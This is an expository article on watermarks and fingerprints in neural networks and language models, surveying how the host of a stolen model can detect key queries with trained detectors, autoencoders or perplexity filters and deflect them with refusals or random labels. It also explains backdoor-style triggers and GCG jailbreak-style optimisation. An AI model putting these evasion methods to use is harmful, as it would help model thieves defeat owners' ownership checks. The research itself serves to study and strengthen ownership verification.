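# How the host of a stolen model can dodge ownership checks by detecting watermark key queries

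## The black-box ownership check and where the host can interfere

A watermark in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network's maker trains into it so as to recognise the network later in somebody else's hands. Makers want this because a good model costs a great deal to train and almost nothing to copy. Anyone who gets hold of its weights, the numbers learned in training, has the whole model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model, which an employee of a partner firm had made public. In another case from 2024, the team behind a model named Llama3-V derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit, and withdrew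 it after public scrutiny.

A thief who wants to earn money from a stolen model will usually run it as an online service. The party that trained and watermarked the model is the owner, and the operator of the suspect service, who holds the stolen weights, is the host. For language models, *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes an owner who can submit queries and observe responses, like any other customer, but has no access to the weights, the activations (the values that pass through the network as it computes), the gradients or the training records. A test of ownership under these conditions is a black-box check, in which the owner looks for the watermark in the responses. Because every query and response passes through the host, a host who can tell which queries belong to the test can answer those differently and leave the stolen model unchanged.

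### Marking the model and querying the suspect

The first watermark for deep networks was stored in the weights. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) had the owner choose a secret vector, then train the model so that multiplying the vector with a certain weight matrix gave a prescribed result. The owner needs the weights to read this mark, which a thief's service does not provide. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) and *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) moved the mark into the model's answers, an approach usually called trigger-set watermarking.

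Suppose the owner has a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The owner takes photographs of ships from the training data, stamps the word "TEST" on them, labels the stamped copies "airplane", and trains the model on these and the ordinary photographs. The trained model labels an unstamped photograph of a ship "ship" and a stamped one "airplane". The stamped photographs are the key queries, "airplane" is the key answer, and these query-answer pairs make up the trigger set. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) illustrates the method of Zhang and colleagues with this ship example. IBM's patent on the method, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), uses an automobile instead. A network can learn both jobs because it has far more parameters than its task requires. Attackers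 use the same spare capacity to plant hidden misbehaviour, called a backdoor, in other people's models.

Keys need not carry a stamp. Zhang and colleagues also tried pictures from an unrelated task, such as a handwritten "1" with the label "airplane", and images with added noise. Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract pictures and gave each one a class at random. Once a model has learned to respond to a stamp, any stamped photograph should trigger that response, so the owner can make new keys at will. Abstract pictures with random labels are a fixed set, because the model memorises them one by one. Learning the stamp takes many more examples, though. For the ten-class photographs, Namba and Sakuma trained on 40,478 stamped images, compared with 30 keys for each of the two schemes that rely on memorising.

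The watermark has little effect on the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, Adi and colleagues measured 93.4% accuracy without a watermark and 93.7% to 93.8% with one. The watermarked models also gave the assigned answer to every key query.

Later the owner comes upon a service that looks suspiciously like its own. It sends *n* key queries, notes the labels that come back, and works out the match rate, the share of key queries to which the service returns the key answer:

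$$\text{match rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g(x_i) = t_i\,\right]$$

*g* is the suspect service, *x<sub>i</sub>* a key query and *t<sub>i</sub>* its key answer; the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the match rate exceeds a threshold, which Namba and Sakuma set close to 1, the owner concludes that the service runs the marked model. For example, if the owner sends 20 stamped ship images and the service labels 19 of them "airplane", the match rate is 0.95. An independently trained classifier would label nearly all of them "ship" and score close to 0. Abstract pictures have no true class, so an unmarked model sometimes gives the key answer by chance. Adi and colleagues found match rates of 7.0% for an unmarked model with ten classes and 1.0% for one with a hundred.

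Nobody has settled where the threshold belongs. A stolen model may have lost some of its keys through further training since the theft, which is why Adi and colleagues tolerate a small share of misses. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, marked 55 models with 11 schemes and then attacked them. They found it hard to name a minimum match rate that proves ownership, so they reported results for minimums from 10% to 80%. Plain retraining defeated the watermarks on 19 models when the minimum was 10%, and on 36 when it was 80%.

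Two precautions make the result easier to defend. Gu and colleagues describe a control query, in which the owner also sends a photograph without the stamp and expects its true label. This rules out a service that labels everything "airplane". Adi and colleagues guard against a dishonest accuser by having the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the keys before the check. Others cannot read the committed keys and the owner cannot alter them, so nobody can make up keys to fit a model they already have access to.

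### What the host has and what it lacks

The two parties see different halves of the same exchange.

| | Owner | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the service | No | Yes |
| Key queries | Yes | Only as unlabelled inputs, once they arrive |
| List of key answers | Yes | No |
| Other customers' queries | No | Yes |
| Answer as the model computes it | No | Yes |
| Answer as the service delivers it | Yes | Yes |

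Researchers must decide whether to assume that the host also knows the watermarking method. Lee and colleagues consider two kinds of host. One knows only that the model carries some watermark. The other, which they call "adaptive", knows which scheme the owner used, but not the source images, the trigger set or the training data. They think watermarks should be tested against the adaptive host, since an insider can always leak an algorithm. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, likewise assume that the host of a language model can rerun the procedure that generates keys, but does not know the random choices that produced the owner's keys.

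The host is also limited by how much data it has. Namba and Sakuma gave their host a small sample of the kind of data the owner had trained on, equal to 10% of the training set's size for photographs, 5% for traffic signs and 1% for handwritten digits. They gave less for the easier tasks because a host with more data could train a good classifier from scratch and would have no reason to steal one. Other tests give the host more data. Lee and colleagues allowed it half of the test set, and Adi and colleagues let it retrain with as many examples as the owner had used. A scheme can survive a host with 1% of the data much more easily than a host with far more, so anyone comparing published results has to check this figure first.

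The same reasoning applies to language models. Nasery and colleagues assume that the host cannot run a different model as good as the stolen one. If it could, it would easily evade the check by having the second model rephrase every answer, which would remove the key answers. But such a host could also serve its customers from the second model and not use the stolen one at all. Similarly, in the ship example, a host with its own equally good classifier would get "ship" for the stamped photograph and the right label for everything else, so it would not need the stolen classifier.

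The argument is sound but does not cover two cases. The host could use a weaker helper model, which would be useless for the whole service but might do well enough on the few queries that look like keys. The host may also have stolen models from more than one owner. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, considered a host with several stolen classifiers of similar quality who returns whichever label gets the most votes. Only one of the classifiers was trained to recognize the "TEST" stamp, so the others outvote it.

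### Removing the mark and evading the check

A host can try to make the check fail by changing the model or by changing the queries it receives. In Namba and Sakuma's notation, *f* is the marked model and *x* is a key query, so a host who does nothing returns the key answer, *f*(*x*). A host who tries to remove the watermark changes the model, for instance by retraining it or by pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. The service then returns *f̃*(*x*), the altered model's output for the original query. Namba and Sakuma's own attack leaves the model alone and returns *f*(*x′*), the original model's output for an altered query. It alters the query with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from ordinary pictures, it tends to rebuild the stamped ship without its stamp. The model then receives a picture of a plain ship,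 the service returns "ship", and the owner records a miss.

On the ten-class photographs with a grey "TEST" stamp, the autoencoder cut the match rate from 100% to 6.9%, while pruning cut it only to 57%. With the same kind of stamp on handwritten digits, pruning cut the match rate to 0.3%, while the autoencoder left it at 99%. The autoencoder processed every key image in this comparison, so the figures apply only once the host has identified the keys, which is a separate problem. Still, they are enough to show that a watermark's resistance to retraining and pruning is a poor guide to its resistance to a host who edits queries. Early work mostly tested resistance to retraining and pruning. Of the 11 schemes Lee and colleagues examined, they counted only three whose original papers had tried an evasion attack. When Lee and colleagues tried one, all 11 proved vulnerable.

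Hitaj and Mancini asked in 2018 whether a host that cannot remove a watermark can still evade the ownership check. In their set-up, a gateway sits between the customer and the model, and the host can interfere at three places in it.

One place where the host can interfere is the incoming query. The host can clean it, as the autoencoder does, or inspect it and decide whether it looks like a key. Cleaning every query also degrades ordinary photographs and makes the service worse, so the host has a reason to single out suspicious queries. But whenever it mistakes an ordinary query for a key, it risks giving a paying customer a wrong answer.

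The host can also interfere with the outgoing answer, delivering something else after the model has produced "airplane". Deflection means answering a suspected key query differently from how the stolen model would, and it can happen at the query or at the answer. Refusing outright would be simplest, but Hitaj and Mancini point out that this may make the owner suspicious, so their service returns a random class instead. With ten classes, a random answer still matches the key answer one time in ten, which is about what an innocent model scores on abstract pictures.

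The host also keeps a log of past queries. One image of a ship with a stamp on it might pass for a customer's odd photograph, but twenty images with the same stamp in the log will not. The host still has the log after the check ends, and Adi and colleagues concede that a host who has learned the keys can train them out of the model.

Altering queries or answers does not remove the watermark from the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the stamped ship images through the model directly and get the answer "airplane". Some ownership checks for language models inspect the model's internals and need no key queries. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) names two, HuRef, which uses the parameters, and REEF, which compares internal representations, and rules both out for services that return only text. The obstacle is getting access,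 since Lee and colleagues expect a host to open its model only under litigation. An owner has reason to prefer a host who evades the check to one who removes the watermark, because the evading host's model still contains the evidence. For the same reason, a low match rate from a remote service does not clear the host.

The method doesn't work on models that never go online. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* lists this as one of its caveats and reports the reply of Marc Stoecklin, one of the IBM inventors, that thieves have less reason to copy a model they cannot sell access to.

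### "Fingerprint" in work on language models

Most recent research on these checks concerns language models, where the scheme is usually called fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a set of pairs (*q*, *r*), each made up of a text query *q* and the unusual response *r* that identifies the model. The owner either trains the pairs into the model or searches an existing model for queries that already produce telling responses. *CTCC* (2025) traces the trained-in kind directly to the backdoor methods of Adi, Zhang and their colleagues. The key query may consist of rare tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or ordinary ones. *MEraser* (2025) also presents a method for erasing fingerprints from a model.

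Papers use "fingerprinting" and "watermarking" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues explain that "fingerprinting" once meant only techniques that leave the model unchanged, but that authors later applied it to backdoor watermarks too. Xu and colleagues accept this wider use and call the trained-in kind "invasive". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, instead reserve "watermark" for anything the owner deliberately embeds. They cite one paper that calls such a trigger-and-response scheme "instructional fingerprinting" and another that calls it "backdoor watermarking", so readers have to look at what the owner does rather than rely on the label. Text watermarking is a different technique that puts a statistical signal into a model's output, chiefly so that people can trace the text.

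The measurements used for classifiers also apply to language models. *EverTracer* (2025) calls the match rate the "fingerprint success rate". Nasery and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of key queries that fail to verify when the host evades, which is one minus the match rate. But what counts as a match differs. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, which either matches the key label or doesn't. A language model returns a passage of text, and Nasery and colleagues found no consensus on how to compare it with the key answer. The strict rule they examine requires the passage to begin with the key answer, while the most lenient accepts a single keyword from the answer anywhere in the passage. The same output can therefore pass one owner's check and fail another's.

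## How a host detects and deflects key images

A host that wants to spoil an ownership check without ruining its service has to pick out the few queries that are part of the check. Two early papers worked out how to do this for image classifiers. In 2018, Hitaj and Mancini trained a small network on example key images to recognise others. In 2019, Namba and Sakuma used no example keys and looked for images that differ from the host's ordinary ones. Later tests have mostly reused one of these two designs.

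### A detector built from the stolen network

Hitaj and Mancini's voting scheme needs more than one stolen model, but they also designed an attack that needs only one. In this attack, a classifier in front of the service sorts every query into "clean" or "possible key".

To build the detector, the host collects clean pictures like those its customers send and odd pictures like those an owner might use as keys. Hitaj and Mancini used equal numbers of both. They took the clean pictures from an existing research collection, and for the odd ones they used abstract images, some from online repositories and some from a Python script. The host then removes the stolen network's last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a class. For each picture, the remaining layers produce a list of numbers called a feature vector. The host trains a small network of three layers,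 with 512, 256 and 2 units, to tell the feature vectors of clean pictures from those of odd ones. The stolen network has already learned to describe pictures, so the small network has little left to learn. Each of the 50 passes over the training data took less than two seconds on an ordinary laptop.

Five well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stood in for the stolen model. The detector built on ResNet50 was right 95.81% of the time. Accuracy was 93.3% for VGG19, 93.1% for Xception, 93% for VGG16 and 92.97% for InceptionV3.

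Hitaj and Mancini conclude that fewer than 10% of key queries would get past the detector, but this does not quite follow from its accuracy, which counts mistakes on both key and ordinary pictures. If half the test pictures are keys, 93% accuracy could mean that the detector misses 14% of the keys and flags no ordinary pictures, or that it catches every key and flags 14% of the ordinary pictures. The published figures do not separate these cases, which are very different for a host with paying customers.

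The host answers flagged queries with a random class, so a flagged key still matches with probability 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of classes. If the detector flags a share *d* of the keys and the marked model answers the rest as trained, the expected match rate is (1 − *d*) + *d*/*L*. At *d* = 0.93, this is about 16% with ten classes and 7% with a thousand, far below a threshold close to 1.

Hitaj and Mancini tested the detector on the same sort of key they had trained it on, which made the test easier. They also tried adding altered photographs to the training set to cover keys that are not abstract images, but the host still has to guess in advance what the keys look like. A survey, *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023), argues that the detector cannot defeat keys made with patterns or noise, or keys drawn from the same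 distribution as the training data, because the host cannot train it well without knowing more about the watermark.

A host that knows the watermarking method can detect key images much more reliably. Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, gave the host 10% of the training data and let it make its own keys by following the published recipes. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen key as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary picture, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A plain three-layer detector scored above 0.94 against the earlier schemes, and one that used the early layers of a ResNet-18 network, as Hitaj and Mancini's design does, scored 0.98. The two detectors scored only 0.5 and 0.65 against Li and Zhang's own "blind" watermark, which hides a logo inside an ordinary photograph.

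So the survey's objection holds only if the host doesn't know the scheme. A host can make keys with every published method and train on all the resulting keys. An owner who uses one of those methods should assume the host has done so.

### Comparing a picture with its reconstruction

In Namba and Sakuma's setup, the host needs only ordinary pictures to train the autoencoder, 5,000 for the ten-class photograph dataset. The trained autoencoder reconstructs ordinary pictures well but tends to damage anything unusual. The host can then test a query *x* against its reconstruction AE(*x*) in two ways.

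One test compares the pixels. The host adds up the squared differences between the picture and its reconstruction, a sum called the reconstruction loss:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \lVert x - \text{AE}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

An ordinary image of a ship comes back nearly unchanged, so its loss is small. A stamped image of a ship comes back with the stamp faded or gone, and every altered pixel adds to the loss.

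The other test compares the stolen model's answers. For each picture the model *f* produces a list of probabilities, one for each class. Given the stamped ship, it puts nearly all the probability on "airplane". Given the reconstruction without the stamp, it puts most of it on "ship". The host measures the gap between the two lists, *P* = *f*(*x*) and *Q* = *f*(AE(*x*)), by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

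$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{B_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{B_i}, \qquad B = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they have no class in common.

The host also needs a threshold for each quantity. Namba and Sakuma computed both quantities for the host's own ordinary pictures and set each threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of those pictures stay below. Each test therefore flags about 5% of ordinary pictures. The host treats a query as a key if either value exceeds its threshold, so the combined false-alarm rate must lie between about 5% and 10%. The service returns *f*(AE(*x*)), the stolen model's output for the reconstruction, if the query is flagged, and *f*(*x*) otherwise.

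### Which keys the tests caught

Namba and Sakuma tested nine kinds of key on four image datasets. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of keys that at least one test flagged, and the second is the match rate when the host runs every key through the autoencoder, flagged or not. Without interference, every match rate was 100%.

| Key image | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes |
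|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey "TEST" stamp | 100% / 99% | 14% / 39% | 98% / 6.9% | 92% / 6.4% |
| Blue "TEST" stamp | not tried | 95% / 20% | 100% / 2.1% | 100% / 2.6% |
| Symbol | 100% / 0.07% | 37% / 1.9% | 98% / 1.7% | 91% / 1.0% |
| Grey heart | 100% / 96% | 21% / 8.1% | 99% / 2.1% | 96% / 1.6% |
| Red heart | not tried | 10% / 28% | 98% / 39% | 99% / 35% |
| Picture from an unrelated task | 28% / 100% | 12% / 78% | 27% / 100% | 3.7% / 68% |
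| Photograph or digit with added noise | 49% / 100% | 51% / 5.1% | 100% / 1.4% | 100% / 0.8% |
| Adversarial example | 23% / 100% | 3.3% / 90% | 100% / 73% | 47% / 56% |
| Pure random noise | 100% / 40% | 100% / 10% | 100% / 23% | 100% / 0% |

An adversarial example is a picture with small changes that make a model misclassify it. The owner trains the marked model to classify it correctly and uses the correct label as the key answer.

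On the ten-class photographs, the tests together caught nearly every stamped key, but no single test did. The reconstruction loss flagged only 9% of the grey hearts, because a small grey shape changes few pixel values by much. The divergence flagged 97% of them, because losing the heart changed the model's answer. For red hearts, the loss flagged 98% and the divergence flagged 18%.

On traffic signs, the same tests caught 14% of the grey "TEST" stamps and 10% of the red hearts. Among the stamped keys, only the blue "TEST" was easy to detect. Namba and Sakuma do not explain the difference, but their figures suggest a poor autoencoder. Reconstruction changed the model's answer for 61% of the signs with a grey stamp, but the divergence test flagged only 6.7% of them. The most likely reason is a very high threshold, which would result if reconstruction also changed the model's answers to more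 than 5% of *ordinary* signs. The host had only about 1,960 pictures, or roughly 46 for each of the 43 kinds of sign.

Key images from an unrelated task got through almost everywhere. On the ten-class photographs, the owner's key was a handwritten "1" with the key answer "airplane". The tests flagged 27% of these keys, and the model still answered "airplane" every time after the autoencoder had reconstructed the images. A white stroke on a black background is probably simple enough for the autoencoder to copy, although it was trained only on photographs. A person would notice such a query at once, and a detector of Hitaj and Mancini's type probably would too if its training examples included a few handwritten digits.

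On handwritten digits the host recognised every grey "TEST" stamp and then failed to deflect it, because reconstruction hardly ever changed the model's answer.

A host that follows the whole procedure reconstructs only the keys it flags. If *d* is the share of keys flagged and *r* is the match rate after reconstruction, the owner can expect a match rate of about (1 − *d*) + *d* × *r*, assuming that flagged keys survive reconstruction as often as other keys do. For the grey "TEST" stamp, this gives about 9% on the ten-class photographs and 91% on traffic signs, so the attack defeats the ownership check on the photographs but barely weakens it on the signs.

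### What the service answers to a flagged query

When the host suspects that a query is a key, it can refuse to answer, return a random label, or return the model's answer for a cleaned copy of the image.

A refusal never matches the key answer, but the owner can easily notice it. If the service labels a photograph of a ship and then rejects the same photograph with "TEST" stamped on it, the owner learns that something is filtering the queries. A host may still refuse, and the threat model in *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes a host that blocks particular queries. If the host flags a customer's ordinary picture by mistake, the refusal is inconvenient, but the customer knows that the service has failed and can try another picture.

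A random label hides the filter better, though how well depends on the key. An abstract picture has no right label, so any label will pass. An innocent classifier would nearly always label a stamped ship "ship", so "frog" would look suspicious. If twenty stamped ships got labels scattered over ten classes, the answers would not look like the output of a working classifier. If the service draws a fresh label each time, the owner can also expose the filter by sending the same picture twice. The host can prevent that by computing the label from the picture, so that repeated queries get the same answer. This is the worst of the three replies for customers, since they get a wrong label with no sign that anything is amiss.

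The host could even avoid the 1/*L* chance of a match. It sees the stolen model's answer before it replies, and if the query is a key, that answer is the key label, so the host can pick at random from the other labels. But matching no keys could look suspicious, because an innocent ten-class model matches some abstract keys by luck. If each key has a one-in-ten chance of matching, an innocent model misses all of 20 keys about 12% of the time, so the owner would have no reason to suspect evasion. It misses all of 100 keys less than once in 30,000 tries.

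Classifying the cleaned picture gives the most natural reply. The stamped ship comes back as "ship", as it would from a classifier without the watermark. A customer whose picture the host flags by mistake often still gets the right label, because the reconstruction of an ordinary ship usually looks like a ship. But the host depends on the autoencoder to remove the mark, and it failed to do so for the grey stamps on handwritten digits. Random labels would have cut the match rate there to 10%.

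### What false alarms cost the host

Suppose that the stolen model is right with probability *A* and that the host mistakes a share *a* of ordinary queries for keys. It answers the other 1 − *a* normally, and *A* of those answers are right. The flagged ones get a random label, which is right one time in *L*. The accuracy that customers see is therefore

$$(1-a)A + \frac{a}{L}$$

With *A* = 0.95, *L* = 10 and *a* = 0.05, accuracy falls from 95% to about 90.8%. The formula treats false alarms as equally likely on easy and hard pictures. The pictures a detector wrongly flags are probably ones the model misclassifies more often, so the real loss should be somewhat smaller.

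Namba and Sakuma found that cleaning flagged pictures lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points on the ten-class photographs, depending on the watermark, and by 2.6 to 4.9 points on traffic signs. At their false-alarm rates of 5% to 10%, the formula gives a loss of about 4 to 8 points on the ten-class photographs if the host assigns random labels instead. Cleaning lowers accuracy by roughly half as much or less, so a host has reason to prefer it wherever it removes the mark.

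The damage looks larger when counted in queries. The table assumes a service that handles a million ordinary queries a day, an owner who sends 100 keys in one day, random labels, *A* = 0.95 and *L* = 10. The last column is for a detector with an AUC of 0.98, the best figure that Li and Zhang reported against the published keys. It also assumes that the detector's scores for keys and for ordinary pictures follow bell curves of equal width.

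| False-alarm rate | Ordinary queries flagged per day | Correct answers lost per day | Accuracy for customers | Keys caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 850 | 94.9% | 43 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,500 | 94.2% | 72 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 42,500 | 90.8% | 90 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 85,000 | 86.5% | 95 |

On the day the owner checks, a host with a false-alarm rate of 5% loses about 470 correct answers for each key it catches. Fewer than one in 500 of the queries it flags that day are keys. Because the host doesn't know when the owner will check, it loses correct answers this way every day. If the owner checks once a year, the host loses more than 15 million correct answers to deflect 90 keys.

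The host doesn't need to catch every key, so it can choose a stricter detection threshold and lose less accuracy. If the owner requires a match rate of 80%, the host only has to spoil a little over a fifth of the keys. In the first row of the table, the detector catches 43 of them, which lowers the match rate to about 62% and accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. If the owner accepts a match rate of 30% as proof, the host has to catch about 78 keys. The same detector then needs a false-alarm rate near 1.6%, which lowers accuracy by about 1.4 points. The accuracy the host loses therefore depends largely on the match rate the owner requires, and the loss is small when the owner demands a near-perfect match.

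How much accuracy a host will give up is a matter of judgement. Lee and colleagues discarded attacks that lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, reasoning that the host needs a working service. With *A* = 0.95 and *L* = 10, that limit allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5.9%. If Hitaj and Mancini's detectors were wrong equally often on keys and ordinary pictures, their false-alarm rates would be between 4.2% and 7.0%, a range that includes the limit. Hitaj and Mancini argue that the service stays good because the stolen model is good, but they don't report the service's accuracy with the detector in place.

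### What later tests found

Later work showed that detection depends heavily on the host's own pictures. *WAFFLE* (2020) concerns federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without sharing their data. A dishonest participant already has the model, and can run it as a service and train a detector on its own share of the data. The experiment had 100 participants and a ten-class photograph model with an accuracy of about 82.5%. When every participant held a balanced sample of all the classes, a single cheat caught 64% of the keys with 0.8% false alarms. When the data were unevenly spread, as they usually are in practice, a single cheat caught 89.5% of the keys but also flagged 53% of ordinary pictures. If the host gave flagged pictures random labels, customers would see an accuracy of about 44%, by the formula above. Even when 50 of the 100 participants pooled their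 uneven data, the false-alarm rate was still 4.8%.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the host held half of the test set and trained a separate autoencoder for each class. For each query, it reconstructed the image with the autoencoder for the class that the stolen model assigned. It then compared the original and the reconstruction using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of absolute pixel differences and a sum based on squared pixel differences. The thresholds allowed at most 0.1% false alarms on the autoencoders' training images. On an equal mix of key and ordinary images, where guessing would be right half the time, the detector was at least 85% accurate for 38 of the 55 watermarked models.

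The biggest change was on traffic signs. Lee and colleagues detected stamped signs with 97.6% accuracy, though most had slipped past Namba and Sakuma's tests. Their host had over 6,300 pictures of signs, more than three times as many as Namba and Sakuma's, as well as the separate autoencoders. The 2019 table therefore shows only which schemes were safe from a host with little data.

Detection still failed for handwritten digits used as keys for ten-class photographs, with an accuracy of 49.7%, no better than guessing. For abstract pictures used as keys for the same photographs, accuracy reached only 67.5%, far below what Hitaj and Mancini's trained detector achieved on ImageNet networks. With 200 classes of photographs and just 25 pictures to train each autoencoder, accuracy was lower for most schemes. Keys that are ordinary training pictures with a changed label withstood the attack best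 overall.

The real false-alarm rate may also be well above the 0.1% limit. On handwritten digits, the detector's accuracy was about 98.3% for four quite different schemes. If it caught every key in those tests, all its errors were false alarms, and the false-alarm rate was about 3.4%. An autoencoder rebuilds the pictures it trained on better than new ones, so a threshold set on those pictures will probably flag far more than 0.1% of real traffic. To find its true false-alarm rate, a host has to test the detector on pictures the autoencoder has never seen.

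Off-the-shelf tools did much worse. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two standard methods for finding unusual data, neither of which learns from examples of keys. Local Outlier Factor looks for points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, and Isolation Forest looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Across seven watermarks and four sets of pictures, they caught between 0% and 46% of the keys and flagged about 8% to 21% of the clean pictures. On ten-class photographs, Local Outlier Factor flagged 10% of both the keys stamped with "TEST" and the clean pictures, so it could not tell them apart. It flagged none of the abstract pictures used as keys on any of the four sets. These results come from a paper proposing a rival watermark, and its detectors are weaker than those of Lee and colleagues, so they show only that a careless host fails,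 not that a determined one would.

A host could also borrow tests from research on backdoors. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) describes one called STRIP, which blends the incoming picture with several clean ones and checks the model's predictions for the blends. A plain ship blended with a dog, a truck and a bird should produce varied answers. If the blends of a stamped ship keep producing "airplane", the stamp must be driving the answer. The test requires several extra runs of the model per query. According to the study, sufficiently subtle triggers escape tests that look only at the input, but a trigger hidden in the pixels can still stand out in the model's features. The host has the weights and can compute those features, so it may detect keys that look normal to the owner.

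The same split appears in text-to-image models, where the key is a phrase in the prompt. *Cert-LAS* (2026) reports an audit of two watermarks for these models. The auditor inspected each prompt by using the language model GPT-2 to compare how surprising each word was in context with how surprising it was on its own. If a prompt looked suspicious, the auditor removed the suspected trigger and compared the pictures generated with and without it. Auditing the pictures detected one of the watermarks, SleeperMark, only 2.45% of the time, while auditing the prompts detected it more than 95% of the time.

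## How a host filters key prompts sent to a language model

A host that serves a stolen language model can screen incoming text much as the hosts in the image experiments screened pictures, often with less work. Namba and Sakuma's host had to train an autoencoder on its own photographs to measure how unusual a query was. For text, the host can download a small language model and use it to measure this without any training, and many key prompts are so odd that almost any such model will give them an extreme score.

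### Why many key prompts stand out

An owner who wants keys for a model without training it further usually finds them with a search method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). People also use GCG to find jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training. The owner picks a target answer, starts from a string of tokens, and repeatedly replaces single tokens with the ones that most raise the probability of that answer. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the resulting keys are usually gibberish.

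Nasery and colleagues attacked three schemes that rely on this search. ProFLingo puts 32 optimised tokens in front of an ordinary question to make the model answer wrongly, for instance that the sun rises in the north. RoFL starts from random tokens, records the model's reply, and then adjusts the prompt until the model and several others derived from it all give that reply. MergePrint optimises its prompts in a similar way and then trains the model on them, so that the keys still work if somebody blends the model's weights with another's.

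RoFL's key prompts are odd by design. In a later version of the method, *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the owner looks for prompts to which the model assigns very low probability. Further training mostly changes how a model handles common language, and Tsai and colleagues derive a bound on how far one training step can shift a key's answer, which tightens as such prompts become scarcer in the new training data. They measure rarity by the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens. A host's perplexity filter computes the same quantity with the sign reversed, so the rarity that protects these keys from retraining also makes them easier for the filter to detect.

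Other keys contain telltale words. In Instructional Fingerprinting, a scheme from 2024, the key prompt is a request to decrypt a jumble of characters from several scripts, followed by "A hint: this is a FINGERPRINT message." The scheme trains the model to begin its answer with "Based on my fingerprint, the message is". This template is public, so a host can search for it with a line of code.

The host can also use the template to check whether its stolen model carries such a mark. Wu, Xue and colleagues (*ImF*, 2025) tried the template on a published model marked this way. They replaced the jumble with a few unrelated characters, kept the hint, and still got the key answer.

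### The perplexity filter

Nasery and colleagues' filter puts a small language model in front of the stolen one. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights. The small model reads the prompt from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the host then computes the log-perplexity:

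$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the small model assigns to each token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each token was about as hard for the small model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

The table compares a plain question with five fragments like those in RoFL keys. One RoFL key contains the string "ultyœuvreshgreg昔者 historical anc". The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

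| Prompt | Probability of each token | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I boil rice | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Five fragments of an optimised key | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 |

To choose a threshold, Nasery and colleagues scored RoFL keys and real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between users and a chatbot. With Llama-3.2-1B as the scoring model, there was almost no overlap between the two groups' scores. The host sets the threshold between the groups and refuses every prompt that scores above it. The filter needs no example keys and neither uses nor changes the stolen model.

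Nasery and colleagues call this score optimal for a simplified case, in which keys are strings of *n* tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of *V* and customers' prompts follow the small model's own probabilities. The best possible test then uses the ratio of a string's probability as a key to its probability as a customer's prompt. The logarithm of that ratio is *n*(*L* − ln *V*), so the host can do no better than rank prompts of equal length by *L*. Real keys are not purely random, because a search has shaped them, and customers do not write the way GPT-2 predicts. The second mismatch causes the false alarms.

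A refusal looks less suspicious from a language model than from an image model, because a legitimate chatbot may well reply to gibberish that it cannot understand the message, and the host of a stolen model can give the same reply. ProFLingo's keys are an exception, because each contains a readable question. The owner can send that question without the optimised tokens, and a service that answers it but refuses the key looks suspicious.

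### What perplexity filters caught

Nasery and colleagues tested 128 keys from each scheme. With Llama-3.2-1B as the scorer, the filter reached a 100% attack success rate against ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint, with little or no loss of utility. GPT-2 was good enough for ProFLingo and MergePrint, and for RoFL keys made for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For RoFL keys made for Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-2 reached only about 90% before utility began to fall.

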